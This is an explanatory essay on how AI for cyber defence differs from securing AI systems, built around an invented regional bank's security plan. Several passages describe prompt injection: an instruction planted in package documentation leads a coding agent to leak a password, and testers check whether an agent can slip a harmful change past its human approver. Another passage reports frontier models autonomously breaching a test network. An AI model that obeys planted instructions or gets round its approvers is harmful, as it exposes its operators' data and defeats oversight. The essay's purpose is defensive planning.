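MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that intruders have used in real break-ins. It groups them by purpose, such as getting in or stealing data. For example, a thief who logs in with a claims handler's password is using "Valid Accounts". A SOC can mark which techniques its detectors would catch. D3FEND is a companion catalogue of countermeasures, such as isolating part of a network.

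ATLAS has the same layout but covers attacks on AI systems. It adds steps that an ordinary break-in does not have, such as gaining access to a model or preparing an attack on a stand-in copy, and its case studies include the Cylance bypass. OWASP, a non-profit group for software developers, publishes short lists of the most serious risks for particular types of program. Prompt injection is first on its 2025 list for language-model applications. People who monitor a chatbot will probably find ATLAS more useful because it is organised around what an attacker does. The chatbot's developers will probably get more from the OWASP lists, which are organised around mistakes they may make.

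A single attack can involve techniques from both catalogues. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in the documentation of a free software package. A company's coding agent reads it and sends out a password, which the attacker uses to log in. ATLAS covers the hidden instruction and ATT&CK covers the login, so a team that plans with only one will prepare for only part of the attack.

The research communities also overlap. *TESSERACT*, a paper on testing malware detectors, appeared at USENIX Security, one of the four leading security conferences. So did the study that extracted training text from GPT-2. Work on training more resistant models appears more often at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR, which SOC staff have little reason to attend. SaTML, a smaller conference that began in 2023, specialises in secure and trustworthy machine learning.

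Public research bodies tend to keep the subjects together. Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre studies the security of AI, AI for security and AI-enabled threats in one programme, according to its *AI Security*. The NCSC likewise includes its AI research problems of October 2026 in its general list of cyber security problems. It introduces them by describing what attackers and defenders can do with the latest models, before it discusses AI as a target.

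The two problems differ most in their measures of success, which managers can easily misread. If a detector flags more real attacks without more false alarms, either it has improved or there are more attacks, and staff can find out which by staging attacks of their own. A rise in the number of messages that a chatbot's filter blocks is harder to interpret, because some may come from honest customers and the count leaves out the attacks that got through.

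### What the skills surveys measure

Surveys about AI and security often cover only one of the two problems, and their sponsors usually have something to sell. SANS, which sells security training and certifications, surveyed 536 practitioners and 57 security leaders in 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges* (2026), 78% of organisations now use AI in their cybersecurity strategy, up from 50% in 2025. Over the same period, the share reporting "significant shortcomings" in threat detection and response rose from 45% to 63%.

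If both percentages describe the same organisations, at least 41% of them use AI and still report shortcomings. AI may not have caused the shortcomings, since attacks may have become harder to detect or teams may have started to expect more. The most common obstacle to integrating AI, named by 40%, was trust in its decisions. In 2025 it had been connecting AI to existing systems. All these figures are about AI for cyber defence, so they don't help a manager judge whether staff could secure a chatbot.

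O'Reilly (2024), which also sells training, surveyed more than 1,300 technology professionals, and 33.9% reported a shortage of AI security skills, particularly on weaknesses such as prompt injection. Yet the top priority for the following year was AI-enabled security tools, at 34.4%, according to Security Magazine's *Over half of tech leaders cite phishing as a top security concern*. Such tools would not fill the skills gap. The largest shortage, at 38.9%, was in cloud security, an ordinary skill that many AI projects also need. Loukides (2026), in *The State of AI Security*, finds that defenders already benefit from AI tools but need new policies, budgets and ways of thinking.

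Darktrace sells defensive AI, and its report *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) shows how a sponsor's interest can blur the two problems. It reports that 92% of security leaders worry about the security implications of AI agents in their workforce, and that 96% say defensive AI significantly improves their capabilities. If an agent has too much access, the company needs to reduce that access whether or not it buys defensive AI, but a reader who sees the two figures together might conclude that buying it would solve the problem.

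### How much of securing AI is new

Those who want to treat securing AI as a separate field argue that ordinary controls miss some of its weaknesses. Database permissions cannot remove a customer's letter from a model's weights, and no coding rule stops prompt injection as reliably as coding rules stop SQL injection. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* concludes that prompt injection needs continuing risk management, not a simple patch. It therefore needs funding every year, whereas an ordinary software flaw might need a single repair.

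The opposing view is that most of the work is existing security practice applied to a new kind of program. BCS's *Securing the age of AI*, an interview with the intelligence agency GCHQ, describes the NCSC as building on long-standing cyber expertise "rather than treating AI as an isolated technology". NIST heard the same view from the people it consulted on its draft AI profile, which divides the field into Secure, Defend and Thwart. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a public working session in April, reports that they felt strongly that the profile should not create something new for AI. NIST's own example is that encrypting a model's weights is no different from encrypting other stored data.

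NIST's example is correct for a file on a disk. A thief who steals an encrypted disk gets nothing useful, whether it holds model weights or payroll records. But the computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and encryption doesn't stop a chatbot from repeating its training data to a customer. NIST chose the part of the problem where its case is strongest. Some commenters argued that other parts, including prompt attacks, weight extraction and risks in the training data, go beyond standard controls.

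Much of the argument was about the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which NIST used where it found nothing special about AI in one of the draft's security outcomes. Commenters complained that nobody knows exactly which practices are standard. A bank's standard practices might include everything its regulator demands, and its lawyers might read the phrase as a second, conflicting set of duties. Others thought the phrase could obscure cases where AI does change the risk. They suggested agreeing on minimum standards for things like agents' privileges, records of where components came from, and tests a system must pass before returning to service after an incident.

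NIST prefers to replace the phrase with "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." This is better because it reports only that NIST looked and found none, so someone could still find one later. NIST's preferred definition is less helpful because it states that an organisation's existing security programme is sufficient for AI systems in these cases. Another proposed definition would have reminded organisations to apply their existing safeguards to AI components, the connections between them and the channels through which they act. That reminder matters because a programme protects a chatbot only if someone has added the chatbot to it.

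NIST also prefers to drop the priority numbers that the draft gives to each outcome. It argues that priorities differ between a hospital and a shop, may clash with those in other NIST profiles, and go out of date quickly. A low rating could also make it harder for a security team to justify money for something its organisation urgently needs. One alternative was to rate the difference between AI and traditional systems for each outcome as minimal, significant or substantial. That would have settled much of the dispute outcome by outcome, or at least shown where people disagree. These were proposals, open for comment until 15 May 2026, so the draft's numbers are not a sound basis for a budget.

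Most of the hours spent securing an AI system go on permissions, logs, updates and backups, which any good security engineer can handle. A few decisions need someone who understands models, such as what data to train on, how to test the system against an attacker who knows its defences, and what a good test result proves. A mistake in one of these decisions can undo the ordinary security work. A small organisation should therefore share the ordinary work across the whole team and train or hire specialists for these decisions, which may take only a few weeks a year.

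### An illustrative plan for a regional bank

The bank in this plan and all its figures are invented. It has 12 security staff and a fixed security budget of $3 million a year. Staff cost $150,000 each, $1.8 million in all, and existing tools cost $800,000, which leaves $400,000 for anything new. The bank runs a chatbot that customers use to report fraud and look up their recent payments, and a coding agent that writes software for its developers. It also has 8,000 unread alerts.

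| Item | Owner | Main control | Measure | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network security | Head of IT operations | Take unneeded systems off the internet, patch the rest quickly and strengthen logins | Hours from a patch's release to its installation | 3 staff and $90,000: $540,000 |
| Alert backlog | SOC manager | Repair noisy rules, then let AI close low-risk alerts | Unread alerts, and staged attacks that the AI wrongly closes | 5 staff and $100,000: $850,000 |
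| Nights, weekends and recovery | Incident manager | An outside service that may isolate machines, and tested backups | Minutes from a staged attack to isolation | 1 person and $120,000: $270,000 |
| Fraud chatbot | Head of the fraud department | The database returns only the logged-in customer's payments | Invented customers' records that skilled testers obtain | 1 person and $50,000: $200,000 |
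| Coding agent | Head of software development | A sandbox without live passwords, and a person's approval for each change | Planted instructions that cause any action outside the sandbox | 1 person and $40,000: $190,000 |
| Management | Head of security | One list of all systems, including AI, with an owner for each | Systems without an owner | 1 person: $150,000 |

The chatbot and the coding agent have owners outside the security team. The head of the fraud department decides what the chatbot is for and can order its removal, so she should also be accountable for what it reveals. The security engineer assigned to the chatbot designs its limits and arranges the tests. The engineers for the chatbot and the coding agent should learn each other's system, because otherwise one resignation would leave the bank with nobody who understands the system that engineer worked on.

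Securing AI takes $390,000, or 18% of the $2.2 million in the table. The only purchase of AI for cyber defence is the $100,000 triage tool, less than 5% of the total. The rest pays for work that the bank would need even if it had no AI. Even the chatbot's engineer will spend most of the year on permissions, logs and account limits. The $50,000 for outside testers pays for specialist skill, at $2,000 a day for 25 days. The bank could use ten days now and five after each of three changes to the model or its connections.

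The coding agent is easy to overlook because customers never see it. It can read the bank's private code, it reads packages and bug reports written by strangers, and it may be able to send data out over the internet. Willison describes these as the three conditions for data theft. The bank can keep the first two and remove the third by letting the sandbox connect only to an internal copy of the packages developers need. The testers then plant an instruction in a package and see whether any data leaves the sandbox. They should also check whether the agent can get a harmful change past the person who approves its code, since blocking the internet would not prevent that.

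The bank should calculate how fast its alert backlog is growing, and why, before it buys a product. On an average day, four of the five analysts are at work, each with six hours for alerts. At five minutes an alert, they can read 288. The bank receives 600 per working day, so the backlog grows by 312. Suppose the SOC manager finds that one faulty rule produces 200 of the 600. An analyst can repair it in a week for about $3,000, after which the backlog grows by 112 a day. If an AI tool then closes half of the remaining 400 alerts, the analysts can read the other 200 and 88 old ones a day, which clears the backlog in about 91 working days.

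The order matters because a supplier could otherwise take credit for closing the 200 false alerts that a $3,000 repair would have removed. Before letting the tool close alerts that nobody has read, the bank should also stage attacks and count how many the tool would have dismissed. If it makes no mistakes on 60 staged attacks, the 3/*n* rule puts its true error rate on similar attacks below about 5%. If that is too high, the bank can stage more attacks or let the tool rank alerts without closing them.

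### How confusing the two problems wastes money

Suppose a customer tells the bank that the chatbot has shown her a stranger's payments. The board wants quick action on "AI security", so the bank spends the $100,000 meant for the triage tool on an AI product that flags unusual network traffic. The product will probably never detect the leak, because the customer logged in legitimately and the chatbot sent her a few kilobytes of text over an encrypted connection, as it does for thousands of other customers. The payments leaked because the database connection did not check who was asking. A developer could add the check in three weeks, for about $9,000.

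The purchase also makes the alert backlog worse. If the new product raises 50 alerts a day and the bank can no longer afford the triage tool, the backlog grows by 162 a day instead of shrinking by 88. The bank could have avoided this with a short trial, in which it set up two fictional customers in a test copy of the system, made the chatbot show one of them the other's payments, and checked whether the product raised an alert.

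The opposite error is to count the chatbot's filter as network defence. Suppose the filter blocks 3,000 messages in a month, some of them probably from honest customers, and the security report lists them all as attacks on the network. The board concludes that the network is well defended and cuts one of the three people who patch it. But none of those messages could have breached the bank's remote-access server, and the filter does not detect an intruder who logs in there with a stolen password.

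That cut would slow patching. If three people need 16 hours to install an urgent patch everywhere, two people need 24, which is the average time attackers took to exploit a new flaw in 2026. The bank would have lost its head start because of a number that measured something else. To prevent this, the security report should list the chatbot and the network separately, each with its own measure from the plan. It should leave out any total for "AI attacks stopped", since nobody can say what a change in that total means.

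### What to do first

The bank cannot start everything at once. Five rules give a sensible order.

1. Stop any loss that is already happening. If the chatbot is showing customers one another's payments, cut its access to the database today.
2. Fix ordinary weaknesses before working on either AI problem if an attacker could use them to reach the same data without touching the AI.
3. Limit what each AI system can reach before paying to make its model harder to manipulate.
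4. Make sure that someone can act on an alert at any hour before buying another detector.
5. Buy AI for a task only once the team measures how well it already does that task.

Under the second rule, basic security comes first for most organisations. An unpatched remote-access server could expose every customer's records, while a better chatbot filter blocks only one route to them. The order would be different for a laboratory whose main asset is an advanced model, although much of the protection for its weights is also ordinary security.

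British officials' warnings about AI-enabled attacks in late 2026 provide a test of the rules. The NCSC's annual review, published on 3 November, blames "years of technical debt" and missing basic protections for weaknesses that AI is now exposing, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Even attackers linked to foreign states often got in through internet-facing applications, using flaws that already had a patch. Experts had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the number of flaws found.

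Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers are using agent software designed for authorised security testing, and running it on cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The software works quickly, searches exhaustively and costs little. But the NCSC found that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses, and that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. *Frontier AI* (2026), published in June by New Zealand's NCSC, had likewise called effective security controls the best line of defence against the flaws that AI discovers.

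This strongly supports putting ordinary weaknesses first. It is weaker evidence about the chatbot, because the warnings concern attackers who use AI, and most of their targets are ordinary networks. But the NCSC warned that attackers can now find a forgotten key or an unprotected API (a connection through which programs request data) in minutes, and that applies to the bank's AI systems too. The chatbot gets customers' payments through an API, and the coding agent may have been given keys to other systems. Limiting what the chatbot and the agent can reach is therefore part of basic security, and the bank should not postpone it until the network is in perfect order.

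A test published on 1 December is harder to reconcile with the rules, because it shows that good practice alone does not keep out the strongest models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, that follows many recommended practices. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, although AISI had not deliberately included a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, so its true success rate on that network is above about 78% at 95% confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, failed every time.

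The conditions favoured the attacker, however. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict the models' use in cyberattacks, and no security team was watching the network. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) notes that a configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. The NCSC believes that defenders keep a structural advantage because they can monitor and change their own environment, but that advantage is lost when a network has no defenders. It warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet its basic standards.

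The test times support the rule about acting on alerts at any hour. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, while its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If the bank's analysts leave at five in the afternoon and return at nine the next morning, the network is unwatched for 16 hours, slightly longer than the median run. Over a weekend it is unwatched for 64 hours, which is longer than the 42.6-hour median run of the slower GPT-6 Astra. According to the NCSC, current attacks are noisy and easy to detect, but this helps only if somebody is there to respond. Future attack software may also be quieter.

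Under the plan, the bank therefore spends more on night and weekend cover than on the triage tool. The outside service must have permission to isolate a machine, because if it can only send an email at 2 a.m., the attacker can keep working until staff read it in the morning. The bank should test the arrangement on a Saturday night.

According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC's first priority is systems connected to the internet. Organisations should disconnect any that don't need to be online and patch the rest within hours. The second priority is old systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, which organisations should replace or take offline. The third is stronger logins, tested backups and incident response practice across the rest of the network. These are all ordinary security measures. The target of patching within hours also makes the bank's patching measure more demanding, since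 many organisations still take days or weeks.

One good objection to finishing the basics before buying any AI is that AI can help with them. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, lists three defensive uses: strengthening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. In a British government trial called Project DROMOS, AI searched the government's own networks for weaknesses. Martin reports that officials had planned a four-week pilot but extended it to live systems, where the AI found hundreds of potential problems, some critical.

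The bank could reasonably run a similar search in its first month, because it needs to know what it has exposed, but its three people may not be able to repair flaws as fast as the search finds them. If it produces 300 findings and they can deal with ten a week, clearing the list will take more than six months. They should start with the flaws that strangers can reach from the internet, and postpone the next search until they have dealt with those. The rule about measuring a task before buying AI for it applies here, so the bank should know how fast it repairs flaws before it pays to find more.

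The warnings also affect the timetable. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. The bank can therefore keep much the same list of things to protect, but it needs shorter deadlines. AISI reports that open models trail the best commercial ones by four to six months. If that gap holds, criminals could download a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra between March and May 2027 and remove its safeguards. The NCSC expects this to happen some time in 2027.

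| Period | Work at the bank |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Restrict the chatbot's and coding agent's access, list everything exposed to the internet and repair the faulty alert rule |
| January to March 2027 | Patch or disconnect exposed systems, start night and weekend cover and test the backups |
| April to June | Stage attacks on the triage tool, let it close alerts if it passes and have outside testers attack the chatbot |
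| July onwards | Review the split of staff and money using the measures in the plan |

The outside testers come late because the access limits will already have reduced the harm a manipulated chatbot can do. If in December the bank cannot restrict the chatbot to one customer's data, it should switch off the payment look-up until it can. Customers could still report fraud, and a clerk could look up the payments for them.
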